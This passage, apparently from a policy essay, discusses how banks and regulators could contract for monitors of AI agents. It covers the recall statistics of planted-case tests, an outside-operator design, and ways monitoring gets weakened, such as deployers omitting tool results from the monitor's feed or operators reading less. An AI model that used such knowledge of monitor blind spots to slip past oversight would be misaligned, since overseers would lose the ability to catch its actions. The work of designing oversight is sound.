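A detection rate is also hard to enforce when each test has few cases. Suppose the contract requires 80% recall and each test has 50 planted cases. If the pass mark is 40 detections, a monitor whose true recall is exactly 80% fails about 42% of the time. Lowering the mark to 36 reduces this to 6%, but a monitor with 70% recall then passes about 45% of the time. The parties would have to combine several months of results before imposing a penalty.

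Under the third design, a deployer would save nothing by shortening what the monitor reads. Deployers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and an outside body would choose the monitor's operator and pay it from the pool, much as in the pollution trial in Gujarat. The design works best for high-risk agents in an industry with a capable regulator, such as banking. Its main weakness is that the deployer still supplies the data. A bank that can't configure the monitor can still leave tool results out of the feed, and the outside operator may not know they exist.

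The outside operator also has its own incentives. If it receives a fixed fee, it keeps whatever it saves by reading less. If it doesn't pay for false alarms, it may flag so much that the bank's staff stop taking the alerts seriously. Anthropic's system for customer-held data partly follows this design because the deployer doesn't run the detection, but Anthropic also sells the model it monitors.

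The best arrangement for the bank would probably combine the first two designs, with signed records of input coverage and planted cases to check that the monitor uses what it reads. A separate operator would be worth the extra cost if the bank or the developer repeatedly fell below the minimum, or if the regulator had reason to doubt their records.
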